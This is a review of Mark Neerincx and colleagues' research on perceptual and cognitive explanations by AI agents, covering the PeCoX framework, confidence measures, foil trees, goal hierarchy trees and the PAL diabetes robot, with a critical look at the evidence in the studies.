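# Mark Neerincx's work on perceptual and cognitive explanations by AI agents

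## The 2018 proposal for two kinds of explanation

An AI agent is a software system or robot that perceives its surroundings and chooses its own actions. In 2018 Mark Neerincx and three co-authors proposed a single framework for explaining an agent's perceptions and actions to the people who work alongside it. A perceptual explanation covers what the agent detected or predicted, and with what confidence. A cognitive explanation gives the agent's reasons for acting, which are its beliefs, goals or emotions.

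*Using Perceptual and Cognitive Explanations for Enhanced Human-Agent Team Performance* (Neerincx, van der Waa and colleagues, 2018), a paper for a conference on engineering psychology and cognitive ergonomics, proposes a framework called PeCoX, for "perceptual-cognitive explanation". Neerincx is a principal scientist at TNO, the Dutch organisation for applied scientific research, and holds a chair in human-centered computing at Delft University of Technology, according to TNO's *Mark Neerincx* page. His co-authors Jasper van der Waa and Jurriaan van Diggelen worked at TNO, and Frank Kaptein was at Delft, where he later completed a dissertation on robots that explain their actions.

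### Explanations in human-agent teams

A human-agent team consists of people and agents who depend on one another to do a shared task. *A Two-Dimensional Explanation Framework to Classify AI as Incomprehensible, Interpretable, or Understandable* (Verhagen, Neerincx and Tielman, 2021) gives the usual reason for forming one: agents often do better than people at complex problems and fast decisions, while people, at least at the time, coped better with uncertainty and surprise. Its running example is a search-and-rescue robot that proposes searching the kitchen. A human partner who hears only the proposal can follow it or ignore it. If the robot adds that its sensors show two trapped people there, the partner can check the claim or point out that somebody has already brought them outside.

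In *Ten Challenges for Making Automation a "Team Player" in Joint Human-Agent Activity*, Klein, Woods and colleagues observed that partners in a joint activity rely on subtle signals to show whether they are still taking part. Their fifth challenge is for a machine to make the relevant parts of its status and intentions obvious to its teammates, and PeCoX starts from this requirement. Harbers, Bradshaw and colleagues (2012) had already argued that explanations could improve coordination, partly because people who know more about an agent's actions and plans can adapt to them more easily. This argument is plausible, but experiments are needed to test whether explanations have this effect.

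Neerincx and colleagues complained that most projects in explainable AI, the field that tries to make AI systems understandable to people, addressed only one well-defined topic each. Some projects dealt with how interpretable a machine-learning model's output is, others with how several agents share knowledge, and others with people's trust in an agent's performance. The partner in the burning house needs to know all at once whether the sensor reading is reliable, why the kitchen should come before the stairs, and how far to rely on the robot. Verhagen and colleagues later matched perceptual and cognitive explanations to a field-wide division between "data-driven" work on black-box learning algorithms and "goal-driven" work on agents that give reasons for their actions.

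### Beliefs, desires and the intentional stance

The division reflects a technical difference between the symbolic and machine-learned parts of an agent. The symbolic parts work with explicit statements and rules that people can read, while the machine-learned parts, such as neural networks, learn their behaviour from data and store it as numbers. In their 2018 PeCoX paper, Neerincx and his colleagues thought it "far from clear" how to get explanations from the learned parts that would be useful to a teammate. They found the symbolic parts much more promising, especially in BDI agents, whose programs hold explicit beliefs, desires and intentions.

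Rao and Georgeff (1995), in *BDI Agents*, justified these three components with an air-traffic system then being tested at Sydney airport. The system receives wind readings from only some aircraft at some moments, so it has to store what it knows about its surroundings and update this information after each reading. This stored information, which may be just a database, is its beliefs. Its desires are its objectives, such as landing one aircraft at 19:00 and another at 19:01 while making the most of the runway, and they may conflict. Its intentions are the course of action it has currently chosen. The system needs to store these too, because working out the best plan again at every step would take too long, but sticking to one plan regardless would fail when the wind changed. Neerincx and his colleagues mostly write "goals" where Rao and Georgeff write "desires".

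In *Intentional Systems*, the philosopher Daniel Dennett (1971) gave a careful basis for talking about a machine's beliefs. He considered how a person might predict a chess computer's next move. From the physical stance, one would trace the effects of the input energy through the circuits, which would work in principle but take far too long. From the design stance, one would follow the program's instructions, but the best chess programs were already too complex for even their designers to do this. An opponent does better to take the intentional stance and work out which move would be most rational, given the aims of chess and the information the machine has.

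Dennett (1981), in *True Believers*, broke the method into steps. One decides to treat the object as a rational agent, works out what beliefs and desires it ought to have given its place in the world and its purpose, and predicts that it will act to further its goals in light of its beliefs. To explain an action that has already happened, one works back to the beliefs and goals that made it the sensible thing to do.

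In 1971 Dennett set aside the question of whether machines really have beliefs, because speaking of "beliefs" or of "belief-analogues" leads to the same predictions. By 1981 he held that anything whose behaviour the strategy reliably predicts is a believer in the fullest sense. PeCoX requires only the 1971 position. In Dennett's examples, such as a thermostat that "believes" the room is warm enough, the observer supplies the belief. A BDI agent's beliefs are entries in its program, so an explanation can cite the entry that led to an action, and a programmer can check whether it did.

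In *Explaining Robot Behaviour*, Kaptein (2020) drew a working definition from this tradition: an explanation of an agent's behaviour consists of one or more reasons or events, put into natural language to communicate the agent's underlying intentions. A reason is a single belief, desire or emotion in the agent's mental state. The definition fits only the cognitive half of PeCoX, because a confidence score alone would not qualify as an explanation.

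### Generation, communication and reception

PeCoX divides explanation into three phases. In the generation phase, the agent works out what there is to tell. In the communication phase, it adapts the content and form of the explanation to the listener. The reception phase concerns how well the listener understands the explanation.

The distinction between perceptual and cognitive explanation applies to how explanations are generated. The proposal includes two methods for perceptual explanation. The first, the Intuitive Confidence Measure, scores how likely a single prediction is to be right. The second finds the "foil", the alternative outcome that a person has in mind when asking "why this?". For cognitive explanation, the agent selects the few beliefs, goals and simulated emotions that best account for its action, because a BDI agent may hold a great many beliefs and goals, and a person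 who had to listen to all of them would understand less.

The agent's beliefs connect the two kinds of explanation. A learned model produces an output, such as a prediction that a patient will probably not finish this week's tasks. The agent stores the output as a belief, and the cognitive part uses it, together with a goal such as keeping the patient on schedule, to choose an action, for example sending a reminder. A cognitive explanation can therefore report the agent's reasons correctly even when the prediction behind them is wrong. A person who hears "I reminded you because I thought you would forget" learns why the agent acted, but needs a perceptual explanation to judge whether the thought was sound. This dependence is perhaps the best argument for putting both kinds in one framework, though the 2018 proposal covers it in only one sentence.

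Neerincx and his colleagues turned to ontologies for the content of explanations. An ontology in this sense is a formal vocabulary, a list of concepts and the relations among them, that a computer can reason over and that people and agents can share. They planned to give the PeCoX ontology a general layer, with concepts such as explanation, confidence and emotion, and lower layers for particular domains and tasks. They also planned to write it as ontology design patterns, which are reusable building blocks. They found that neither of two earlier ontologies of explanation, by Su and colleagues and by Tiddi and colleagues, dealt adequately with the perceptual side or with what a listener needs in a given situation.

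*Explanation*, a project wiki page by van der Waa, Kaptein and Neerincx, defines some of the vocabulary. The "explanandum" is the statement of what needs explaining, and the "explanans" is what someone offers to explain it. The person who wants to know is the "student", and the person who answers is the "teacher". In their example, a patient asks why the diagnosis is type 2 diabetes instead of stress. The diagnosis is the fact, stress is the foil, and the doctor answers with a symptom and a cause that favour diabetes. The definitions allow the patient to accept the answer without checking it, out of trust in the doctor's expertise. The ontology classes this as "interpretation", the meaning that the listener assigns.

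Interaction design patterns, which are reusable plans for part of a dialogue, set the form of the explanations. A pattern specifies what the agent offers unasked, what it provides only on request, and whether it uses speech, text or images. One pattern in the 2018 paper was for operators of ships that hold their position automatically. The system gives a warning and its confidence in that warning, and the operator can then ask for details of the changes and conditions behind it.

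One example in the paper can be followed through all three phases. A support agent has to explain why it advised its user to eat vegetables every day. In the generation phase, the agent selects an emotion (it hopes the user will take the advice), a goal (it wants the user to adopt a healthy lifestyle) and a belief (it thinks the user does not eat enough vegetables). The paper does not specify where the belief came from. If it came from a model that had analysed the user's food diary, the objection "but I had spinach yesterday" would call for a perceptual explanation, and the agent should be able to tell the user which entries it relied on and how sure it was.

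In communication, the agent combines the three elements into one spoken or written sentence, using the verbs "hope", "want" and "think" to identify each one. A different pattern might give only the goal and leave the belief for a follow-up question. Reception concerns whether the user understands why the agent gave the advice. Eating more vegetables would be a further effect, which may not follow even if the user understands the reasons.

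### The PAL system

Most of the health-care examples in this line of work come from PAL, the Personal Assistant for a healthy Lifestyle. TNO (2019), which led the project, reports that it began in March 2015 and lasted 48 months. The European Union funded it. According to CORDIS, the European Commission's database of research projects, PAL aimed to help children aged 7 to 14 with type 1 diabetes manage their condition, so that child and caregivers share the responsibility properly before adolescence. These children have to measure their blood glucose at least four times a day, count carbohydrates before every meal or snack, and calculate and take insulin.

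Neerincx, van Vught and colleagues describe the finished system in *Socio-Cognitive Engineering of a Robotic Partner for Child's Diabetes Self-Management* (2019). Children met a NAO, a small humanoid robot, in hospitals and at diabetes camps, and continued at home with its avatar on a tablet. The tablet also had a diary, quizzes and other educational games. Parents and health professionals had their own dashboards. PAL combined the two kinds of program that PeCoX tries to explain. Learned models estimated how much a child knew and identified the topics of feelings that children wrote about, while BDI-style reasoning produced explanations from goals, beliefs and emotions. An ontology of ten models, including one for explanation, connected the parts of the system.

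PAL suited the framework because its users had good reason to ask questions. Kaptein gives the example of a child who keeps getting quiz questions about hypos, episodes of low blood sugar. The agent might explain that it wants to teach the child about diabetes and believes a quiz on hypos is currently the best way to do that. The same output could also need explaining to several people. A prediction that a child will not complete the week's tasks, for example, calls for different explanations for the child, the parent and the nurse.

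The team built and tested PAL in three cycles. In the second, most of the children stopped using the app some weeks into a three-to-four-month study. The third included a three-month randomised trial that compared an improved version with usual care in 49 children. Diabetes knowledge, self-care and diabetes-related quality of life improved more with PAL, but blood glucose regulation did not. The children in the PAL group received the robot, the games, the goals and the explanations together, so the trial could not isolate the effect of the explanations.

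### What existed in 2018 and what was still a plan

Parts of PeCoX were already running when the paper appeared. Van der Waa had built the confidence measure and compared it with two alternatives in a user study. Kaptein had asked children and adults which explanations of a robot's actions they preferred, and had published a programming framework that gives BDI agents simulated emotions.

The foil method was much less advanced. Neerincx and his co-authors wrote that it *should* learn from users' reactions which foil belongs to which case, and cited a manuscript still in preparation for the details. They nevertheless concluded that foil identification "seems to be an effective method", but reported no test of it. They described the ontology and interaction patterns as "being constructed". Some of this work was never finished. When last edited, in April 2023, the wiki page on explanation was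 still labelled "Under development" and had dots in place of the definitions of goal-based and emotion-based explanations. The documentation was incomplete more than the software, since van der Waa and colleagues also record that PAL's user experiments used these types of explanation.

The paper also gives little evidence. Neerincx and colleagues report positive effects on people's understanding, but they summarise their user studies without participant numbers, scores or statistical tests, so a reader cannot tell from the paper how large the effects were. They name transport, health care and defence as the domains of development and testing, but the worked examples come from a ship and from diabetes care, and none comes from defence.

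The title of the 2018 paper refers to "Enhanced Human-Agent Team Performance", but the paper reports no measurement of whether explanations improve it. Testing this would require giving a team of people and agents a shared task, varying the explanations, and scoring how well the team did. Experiments of that kind came later.

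## Explaining a prediction by confidence and contrast

Both of PeCoX's methods for perceptual explanation treat the learned model as a black box. The Intuitive Confidence Measure (ICM) estimates confidence in a prediction from similar past cases. The foil-tree method contrasts the prediction with an alternative, using a small, readable model that approximates the original near the case in question.

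### How the confidence measure works

A model's overall accuracy is a poor guide to any single prediction, because a model that is right 95% of the time may do much worse in a rare kind of weather. In *ICM* (2018), Van der Waa, van Diggelen and colleagues wanted a score for individual predictions that people with no training in machine learning could follow. Their measure compares the new case with stored cases whose true outcomes are known. Stored cases that ended the way the model now predicts raise the score and those that ended differently lower it, with more similar cases counting for more.

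Van der Waa, van Diggelen and Neerincx (2018), in *The design and validation of an intuitive confidence measure*, give a formula that amounts to this:

C(x) = (sum of the weights of stored cases whose true outcome equals A(x)) / (sum of the weights of all stored cases)

weight of case i = exp(−d(x, i)² / 2σ²)

Here x is the new case, A(x) is the model's output for it, and d(x, i) is the distance between the new case and stored case i. The parameter σ sets how quickly a stored case's weight falls with distance. Suppose a model predicts that a ship will drift, and the memory holds four cases with weights of 0.9, 0.8, 0.5 and 0.2. The ship drifted in all but the third. The score is then (0.9 + 0.8 + 0.2) / 2.4, or about 0.79.

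The ICM's formula never uses the model's past predictions, although the team describes the ICM as carrying the model's past successes and errors over to the new case. A stored case in which the ship drifted counts in favour of a new prediction of drift, even if the model got the stored case wrong. In effect the ICM is a second, simpler predictor, and its score shows how strongly it agrees with the model. The team notes in the workshop paper that the ICM is close to weighted nearest neighbours, a standard method that predicts from the most similar known cases.

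The formula can also give high confidence in unfamiliar situations, because only the relative sizes of the weights matter. Four far more distant cases with weights of 0.009, 0.008, 0.005 and 0.002 would also give 0.79. Van der Waa and colleagues write that confidence should be unknown or uniform when there are no similar cases, but that would require a separate check of how close the nearest cases are.

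*Interpretable confidence measures for decision support systems* (van der Waa, Schoonderwoerd and colleagues, 2020) replaces "intuitive" with "interpretable" and turns the measure into a general framework. Under this framework, a confidence measure should be accurate, rise and fall predictably as evidence comes in, use an algorithm people can understand, and produce values that can each be explained. The framework also uses a new scale from −1 to +1, on which the weights of contrary cases count as negative. The same four cases now give (1.9 − 0.5) / 2.4, or about 0.58. An operator might well react differently to "58%" than to "79%", but neither paper tests how people read the two numbers.

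The measure is simple to explain. The system can tell the user how many similar cases it found and in how many of them the advice would have been correct. This works only if people accept how the system measures similarity. Straight-line distance is easy to explain and may suit a few sensor readings. For images, as the 2020 paper acknowledges, a useful similarity measure may have to come from another neural network, which would be as hard to understand as the model it is meant to check.

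### Tests on a ship-positioning system

The main application was dynamic positioning, which automatically keeps a ship in position and was also an example in the PeCoX paper. A support agent predicts whether the ship will drift and advises the operator to stay at the workstation or leave for other work. If an oil tanker drifts while nobody is watching, it can break its connection to a rig.

Van der Waa and colleagues simulated two years of data from a small vessel, using weather records from a buoy in the North Sea. They trained a neural network to predict whether the ship would drift by less than 5 metres, 5 to 10 metres or more than 10 metres in 15 minutes' time, and it was right in 96.59% of cases. The ICM was better at estimating whether the network's predictions were right than a rival method, which trains a second model to do this using the gap between the network's two highest probabilities.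 The ICM needed about 20 stored cases.

"Accurately" here means only that the score was above one half for a correct prediction or below one half for a wrong one. The test did not check whether predictions with a score of 0.79 come true 79% of the time. The 2020 paper reports that the ICM's accuracy in the ship application was 87%. If that figure refers to the same network, a display that always expressed confidence would have scored 96.59%, yet it would be useless because it would never flag an error. An operator would need to know how many wrong predictions and how many correct ones received a low score, but the papers give neither number.

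In 2020 the team also tested a refined version of the ICM on two public data sets, one of handwritten digits and one on heart disease, with three types of model. Its confidence estimates were about as accurate as the models' built-in scores, and it could adapt when the data changed because new cases replaced old ones in its memory. On this evidence, the main reason to prefer the ICM to a built-in score is that people may find it easier to understand.

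### Whether people understood it, and whether they wanted it

The team tested this with five maritime professionals, all potential users of the ship system. The participants worked with a simulated assistant that attached confidence values to its predictions. In interviews afterwards, they compared the ICM with the rival method and with softmax output, the numbers a neural network assigns to its possible answers. They rated their own understanding on a scale from 1 to 4. The interviewer and a machine-learning expert also rated it, based partly on how the participants explained each measure in their own words.

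All five participants believed they had at least a basic grasp of all three measures. The interviewer and the expert agreed with them only about the ICM, which most participants could explain. But three of the five tended to prefer the rival method, which they had explained least accurately. Nearly all the participants thought it combined the ICM with a probability, and when they explained a confidence value themselves, they described something like the ICM. The PeCoX team concluded that people credited the measures they did not understand with qualities they wanted, but understood the ICM well enough to see its weaknesses. Two participants saw no use for any confidence measure because they thought a system should show only correct predictions.

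The 2020 paper describes these interviews differently. It lists the third measure as Platt scaling, which converts a model's scores into probabilities, and reports that the operators preferred softmax. They reportedly expected a good measure to be complex, because estimating confidence in their own work is hard. In both accounts, the operators understood the ICM best but preferred another measure. With only five operators and conflicting accounts of which measure they preferred, this finding is best treated as a hint. It is awkward for the framework because it suggests that making a measure easy to understand can make it less attractive.

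For the 2020 paper, van der Waa and colleagues also surveyed 40 people online. Participants imagined that a car they had owned for years advised them to switch on its self-driving mode. They rated their past experience with the car's advice as more important for deciding whether to follow it than understanding how the car calculated its confidence (p < 0.001). They also ranked five kinds of explanation. A general summary of past experience did better than no explanation, a forecast of road conditions, or a summary that included a specific occasion when the advice had been wrong. It did no better than a description of the present situation.

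These answers support explaining confidence by past cases, but they also show that people did not much want to hear about the failures. The team suspected confirmation bias and argued for showing failures anyway, because people need them to judge when the advice will be wrong. The survey asked about preferences in an imagined situation, where nobody had to act on a confidence score, and the team left the effect on task performance to future work.

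### Fact, foil and the foil tree

A confidence score does not explain why the model gave this output. A full explanation might list every feature, or measured property, of the case, and there could be dozens. People usually want to know only why the model gave this output (the fact) rather than another they had in mind (the foil), so a contrastive explanation can leave out everything the two have in common.

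Van der Waa, Robeer and colleagues (2018), in *Contrastive Explanations with Local Foil Trees*, turned this into a procedure based on a decision tree, a model that classifies cases through a series of yes-or-no tests such as "is the petal wider than 0.8 cm?". It has eight steps:

1. Take the model's output for the case as the fact.
2. Identify the foil, either from the user's question or by a rule, such as taking the second most likely class.
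3. Collect or generate a set of sample cases, and label them with the model's own outputs.
4. Train a decision tree to separate the foil class from all others, giving more weight to samples that resemble the case in question.
5. Find the leaf, or end point of the tree, where the case lands.
6. Find a nearby leaf that stands for the foil. The team chose the one with the fewest tests in between.
7. Remove the tests that the two paths share, and merge any remaining tests on the same feature.
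8. Put the remaining differences into words.

The nearest foil leaf gives the shortest explanation, but it may cover only a few cases or classify them badly. The team proposed favouring more accurate leaves, which would make explanations longer, but left this for future work. The answers are also asymmetrical, because each question requires a tree that recognises its foil, which is B in "Why A and not B?" and A in "Why B and not A?".

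The team tested the method on three public data sets, using four types of model on each: a random forest, logistic regression, a support vector machine and a neural network. Explanations contained 1.33 tests on average. The average F1 score, on which 1 is perfect, was 0.93 for fidelity (how well the tree matched the model's outputs) and 0.92 for accuracy against the true labels.

| Data set | Features, as stated | F1 of the original models | Mean length | Fidelity |
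|---|---|---|---|---|
| Iris flowers | 4 | 0.93–0.97 | 1.32–1.94 | 0.87–0.97 |
| Pima diabetes | 9 | 1.00 | 0.98–1.66 | 0.94–0.99 |
| Cleveland heart disease | 13 | 0.94–1.00 | 1.19–1.56 | 0.86–0.99 |

The results show that short explanations can follow a model's behaviour closely on small tables of data. The team tested no users, so it is not known from this work whether people find the explanations useful. The foil was always the second most likely class, which may not be the one the person had in mind. This problem cannot arise in the diabetes data, which has only two classes. *Contrastive explanations of BDI agents* (2026), which applies contrast to an agent's actions, recommends letting users name the foil.

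### Two probable errors in the foil-tree paper

The paper illustrates the method with a short dialogue in which the system identifies an iris as *setosa* and the user asks why it is not *versicolor*. The system answers that for *versicolor* the petal width should be at most 0.8 cm and the sepal width more than 3.3 cm. In Fisher's *Iris Plants Database* (1988), however, all 50 *versicolor* flowers have petals at least 1.0 cm wide, while no *setosa* petal is wider than 0.6 cm. Sepals wider than 3.3 cm occur in 30 *setosa* flowers and only one *versicolor*. The printed conditions therefore describe *setosa*, most likely because the fact and the foil were swapped at some point between the tree and the printed text. The UCI Machine Learning Repository's *Iris* page lists errors in two of the *setosa* rows, but correcting them does not affect this conclusion.

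The diabetes results look wrong for a different reason. All four models had a perfect F1 score, whereas an early algorithm reached only 76% sensitivity and specificity on the same data. The paper lists nine features and 769 cases, but OpenML lists 768 cases with eight features plus the class, which is the diagnosis to be predicted. The simplest explanation is that the team accidentally included the diagnosis among the inputs. This would also explain why three of the four models needed only about one test per explanation, since a single test on the diagnosis would be enough. This is an inference, and it would not explain the heart-disease results, where three models also had perfect scores although the stated number of features is 13. In the 2020 paper, models with four heart-disease features and three classes were right in only 74% to 78% of cases.

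Leaving out the diabetes data barely changes the averages, which become 1.43 tests, a fidelity of 0.92 and an accuracy of 0.91. The mistake in the dialogue is more instructive because a fidelity score cannot detect an error made when the rules are put into words. The tree may have matched the model well, but a user who believed the printed explanation would have learned the opposite of the truth.

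### Rules and examples in an insulin task

*Evaluating XAI* (van der Waa, Nieuwburg and colleagues, 2021) tested two styles of explanation with users. Participants without diabetes imagined that they had type 1 diabetes and had to choose a higher or lower insulin dose than usual before a meal. A fictitious system advised them based on three circumstances, such as the temperature, planned exercise or hours of sleep. One group saw only the advice. Another also saw a contrastive rule, for instance that the system advised a lower dose because it was below 10 °C and would have advised a normal dose above 30 °C. A third saw two past situations, one in which the same advice had proved right and one in which the alternative had. The researchers wrote all the explanations themselves, so the study tested these styles at their best and not the output of foil trees.

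The first experiment measured how well 45 people understood the system. After 18 practice situations, they had to predict the system's advice in 30 new ones and identify the circumstance that decided it. Rules helped them identify that circumstance (p < 0.001), but examples did not. The group without explanations already identified it nearly 70% of the time, compared with 33% by chance. Neither type of explanation made people significantly better at predicting the advice (p = 0.264), which is arguably the more useful skill for a teammate.

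People who saw rules also had a stronger feeling of understanding the system than people without explanations. Across all participants, however, this feeling did not correlate significantly with either measure of actual understanding. The ship operators had similarly overestimated their understanding. A developer who asks users whether an explanation helped could therefore get a misleading answer.

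For the second experiment, with 45 different people, the researchers set some of the system's thresholds incorrectly. For example, it advised a higher dose for heat only above 31 °C, when the correct threshold was 26 °C. Participants received feedback during practice and could learn that a third of the advice was incorrect. They then made 30 decisions with the system's help.

Both groups given explanations followed the advice more often than the group given none (p = 0.049 for rules and p < 0.001 for examples). The result for rules is fragile, because the researchers excluded one participant who had followed only a third of the advice, and report that this affected the analysis. They conclude that explanations persuade people to follow advice even when it is wrong. However, they counted correct and incorrect advice together and report no separate rate for incorrect advice.

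The number of correct decisions did not differ significantly between the groups (p = 0.192), although the group with examples scored highest. The researchers had expected rules to improve decisions and examples to make them worse. With 15 people per group, the experiment could easily have missed a moderate benefit. Rules may also have helped little because they gave people the system's threshold, while catching an error required knowing the correct one, which people could only work out from the feedback. Several participants complained that the explanations didn't say why a circumstance mattered, and the researchers thought this lack of causal information was the main problem.

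### Evidence from 2025 and 2026

Larger and more recent studies have had similar results. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) reports an experiment with about 200 people that compared explanations of an AI system's verdict, explanations of its uncertainty and no explanation. The type of explanation did not affect participants' confidence in their decisions or how much they said they relied on the system. Participants were more confident when the system's certainty was high, but only by 0.2 to 0.4 points on a seven-point scale.

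*Does Calibration Affect Human Actions?* (2025) describes a 2020 experiment by Zhang and colleagues in which confidence scores helped people adjust their trust but did not by themselves improve joint decisions. *Referential Uncertainty in Human–AI Collaboration* (2026) explains that decisions did not improve because people also struggled with the cases in which the AI had low confidence. For the ICM, this means that a low score can help a ship's operator only if the operator can judge that situation better than the model. *Referential Uncertainty* also cites work by Schemmer and colleagues in which explanations made people more likely to accept correct advice but no better at rejecting incorrect advice.

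The evidence for contrast is more encouraging when the foil comes from the person's own thinking. *Why Someone Asked "Why"* (2026) cites a 2025 finding by Buçinca and colleagues that contrastive explanations can improve people's own decisions, especially if they address a misconception the person is likely to have. A foil tree that always uses the model's second most likely class does not account for such misconceptions. Working out the intended foil from a bare "why?" was still an open problem in 2026, and according to the paper, no known earlier work had compared the foils a language model infers from such questions with those people infer.

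## Explaining an action by beliefs, goals and emotions

For a cognitive explanation, the main difficulty is choosing which of a BDI agent's beliefs and goals to mention.

### Goal hierarchy trees

A goal hierarchy tree is a diagram of how an agent decides what to do. The main goal at the top branches into sub-goals, which branch again until they end in actions. Beliefs are conditions on the branches, so the agent adopts a sub-goal or performs an action only while it holds the belief that triggers it. The trees derive from hierarchical task analysis, which psychologists use to break complex human tasks into steps.

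Kaptein defines two rules for explaining an action from a tree. One is to cite the belief directly above the action, and the other is to cite the goal directly above it. He applies them to a tree for the PAL robot, in which one action is telling a fictional child, Jimmy, to take dextrose (a sugar) when he has a hypo. The belief-based explanation is that Jimmy does not yet know how to correct his blood sugar during a hypo. The goal-based explanation is that the robot wants to teach Jimmy to cope with hypos.

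Belief and goal explanations are useful for different things. If Jimmy has known about dextrose for years, his mother can spot the robot's mistake when it explains its action by its belief. The goal would still sound sensible, so it wouldn't reveal the mistake, but it tells her more about what the robot may do next.

Neither rule explains why the agent chose this action over another possible one. In Kaptein's design, an agent with several suitable actions picks one at random, so there may be no further reason to give. In *Contrastive explanations of BDI agents*, Michael Winikoff uses trees that can also include preferences. His example is an agent that fetches its own staff card to get coffee from the kitchen. The full explanation has six parts, including that a colleague with a coffee machine was out and that the agent prefers kitchen coffee to shop coffee. If someone asks why it took its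 own card instead of a colleague's, the answer needs only two parts, that its own card was available and that it preferred to use it.

The quality of an explanation also depends on how the programmer structured the tree. In *Guidelines for Developing Explainable Cognitive Models* (2010), Harbers, Broekens and colleagues point out that two trees can produce the same behaviour but different explanations, because the goal above an action may differ. They give the example of an agent that explains cycling to the shop by saying "because I want to go to the shop", and recommend citing the goal one level higher, which is to buy ingredients.

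### Children and parents at a diabetes camp

In *Personalised Self-Explanation by Robots* (2017), Kaptein, Broekens and colleagues compared the two rules in a study of children and adults. They expected adults to prefer goals more strongly than children did. At a Dutch camp for children with type 1 diabetes, they collected usable answers from 19 children aged 8 to 11 and 19 parents.

A NAO robot described nine things it had done for Jimmy. For each action, it gave a belief-based and a goal-based explanation, and participants marked the one that better helped them understand the action. A laptop displayed the text because NAO robots do not always pronounce words well. The children took part in groups of two or three and the parents in groups of four or five, without discussing their answers. Some groups saw the actions or the explanations in reverse order, so that order would not bias the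 results.

The median child chose the goal in six of the nine cases (0.667) and the median parent in seven (0.778). Both groups chose goals significantly more than half the time (p = .007 for children, p < .001 for parents). The difference between the groups was only just significant (U = 112.5, p = .042, r = .33). This U value means that if every parent is paired with every child, the parent chose goals more often in about 69% of pairs, counting ties as half.

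Kaptein suggests two reasons for the difference. First, adults want to know the purpose of a lesson, according to research on adult education, while children assume that it will be useful some day. Second, understanding a belief requires taking the robot's perspective, and children may be more motivated to do this for a robot character. But he also notes that adults are quicker to correct a wrong first guess about someone else's perspective, which should make belief-based explanations easier for them, so the second reason holds only if the children's motivation mattered more. The study did not measure motivation or attitudes to learning, so its results cannot show which reason is correct.

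Kaptein argues that age was the only factor likely to explain the difference within this sample, since the families share hospitals, caregivers and genes. This seems too strong. The children have diabetes and the parents look after them, so the parents may have cared more about the robot's teaching goals because they share those goals. The answers were also not fully independent, because participants sat in groups and many were related, which matters when the p-value is so close to .05. All nine actions came from a single tree about diabetes, and Kaptein left the effects on behaviour and trust for later work.

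### Beliefs, goals or both

Earlier studies had given mixed results. Harbers and colleagues review three of them, all about virtual characters for training. In one, eight navy instructors chose explanations for firefighting aboard a ship, and they mostly chose goals. In another, 20 people with no firefighting experience chose explanations for fighting a house fire, and they chose beliefs in about 64% of cases. In the third, led by Broekens, 30 people who could make pancakes rated explanations of a virtual cook's actions, and they rated goals higher than beliefs.

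Harbers and colleagues thought that expertise might explain this. Beliefs are harder to infer from an action than goals, so they tell a newcomer more. Kaptein used the same idea to explain why his families, who knew diabetes well, preferred goals. But the type of action mattered too, as the share of choices that went to beliefs in the two firefighting studies shows:

| Type of action | Navy instructors | Lay participants |
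|---|---|---|
| One of several that must all be done, in any order | 17% | 50% |
| A step in a fixed sequence | 28% | 34% |
| One of several alternatives | not tested | 85% |
| Done only under a certain condition | not tested | 97% |

The two groups hardly differed on steps in a sequence. Much of the lay preference for beliefs came from actions that depended on a choice or a condition, which the instructors never judged. Expertise may still matter, because the pancake makers rated goals above beliefs even for alternatives (3.0 against 2.4 out of 5). No average rating in that study was above 3.4, so people did not find either kind of explanation especially useful by itself.

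People kept their explanations short when they wrote or assembled their own. The instructors used 1.3 elements on average and the pancake makers 1.7, often one belief and one goal. Harbers and colleagues therefore recommended giving both by default.

*The Role of Perception, Acceptance, and Cognition in the Usefulness of Robot Explanations* (Kopecka, Such and Luck, 2024) tested this recommendation with 468 people in the UK. Participants read about 28 actions by a household robot and rated one explanation for each action from 1 to 7. Each person saw seven explanations of each kind: a belief, a goal, a combination of the two, and a baseline that only restated the action. For example, the belief given for preparing a meal was that it was close to a usual mealtime.

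Combined explanations had the highest median total, 42 out of 49. Beliefs scored 38 and goals 36, a difference that was not significant, and the baseline scored 20. Kopecka and colleagues also subtracted each person's baseline score from the other three, to allow for a general liking for explanations, and then found that beliefs scored significantly higher than goals. The result changed because the second test left out the baseline condition. The subtraction had no effect, since the test uses only the order of each person's three scores, which subtraction leaves unchanged. Any advantage of beliefs over goals is therefore probably small.

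The study gives only modest support for tailoring explanations to the listener. People with a more positive attitude to the robot rated all four kinds of explanation higher, including the baseline. But people who tend to explain behaviour by the interaction between a person and their surroundings gave higher ratings to combined explanations in particular. A designer who knows little about the listener could reasonably start with explanations that give one belief and one goal.

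Full explanations, which include every relevant factor, may do harm. In 2026 Winikoff reported an online experiment with 104 people, who read about a pancake robot and a search-and-rescue drone. One group got full explanations, another got shorter contrastive ones, and a third got none. Contrastive explanations produced more trust than full ones for both systems (p = .009 and p = .042), but neither kind produced significantly more trust than no explanation. In two of the six scenarios, people who got full explanations were less confident that the system had acted correctly than those who got none.

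Participants preferred the shorter explanations in two scenarios and the full versions in two others. In one of the latter, the shorter, contrastive explanation explained why the robot had flipped the pancake with a spatula instead of tossing it. It left out that the pancake was ready to flip, which may have been what people wanted to know.

### Three uses of emotion

People also mention emotions when they explain what somebody did. *The role of emotion in self-explanations by cognitive agents* (2017), a paper from the PAL project, proposes three ways for an agent to use simulated emotions:

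- **To select beliefs and goals.** If the agent's strongest emotion is hope that Jimmy will learn to treat a hypo, the belief and goal behind this hope are good candidates for the explanation.
- **As part of the explanation.** The agent can use emotion words, as in "I hope this quiz will help you".
- **As something to explain.** If a child asks why the robot is disappointed, it can name what it wanted and what it now believes.

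Kaptein, Broekens and colleagues built a first proof of concept (*Self-explanations of a cognitive agent by citing goals and emotions*, 2018). A NAO robot or its avatar played a quiz with the user, chose questions to teach as effectively as possible, and explained its behaviour by citing its goals and simulated emotions.

### Deriving emotions from beliefs and desires

To use emotions in these ways, the agent has to compute them. Kaptein based his method on the belief-desire theory of emotion, developed by the psychologist Rainer Reisenzein. This theory requires only beliefs and desires, which a BDI agent already has, while other theories require judgments that are hard to program, such as whether somebody deserved what happened.

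Each belief has a certainty from 0 to 1, and each desire has a strength u from 0 to 1. When the agent updates a belief about something it desires, its new certainty c′ determines the emotion:

happiness = u, if c′ = 1

hope = c′ × u, if c′ is between 0 and 1

fear = (1 − c′) × u, if c′ is between 0 and 1

Suppose the robot's desire for Jimmy to learn how to treat a hypo has a strength of 0.9, and the robot is 70% certain that he will. Its hope is 0.7 × 0.9 = 0.63 and its fear is 0.3 × 0.9 = 0.27. If it becomes certain that he has learned it, its happiness is 0.9. If it becomes certain that he has not, its unhappiness is 0.9 and its disappointment is 0.7.

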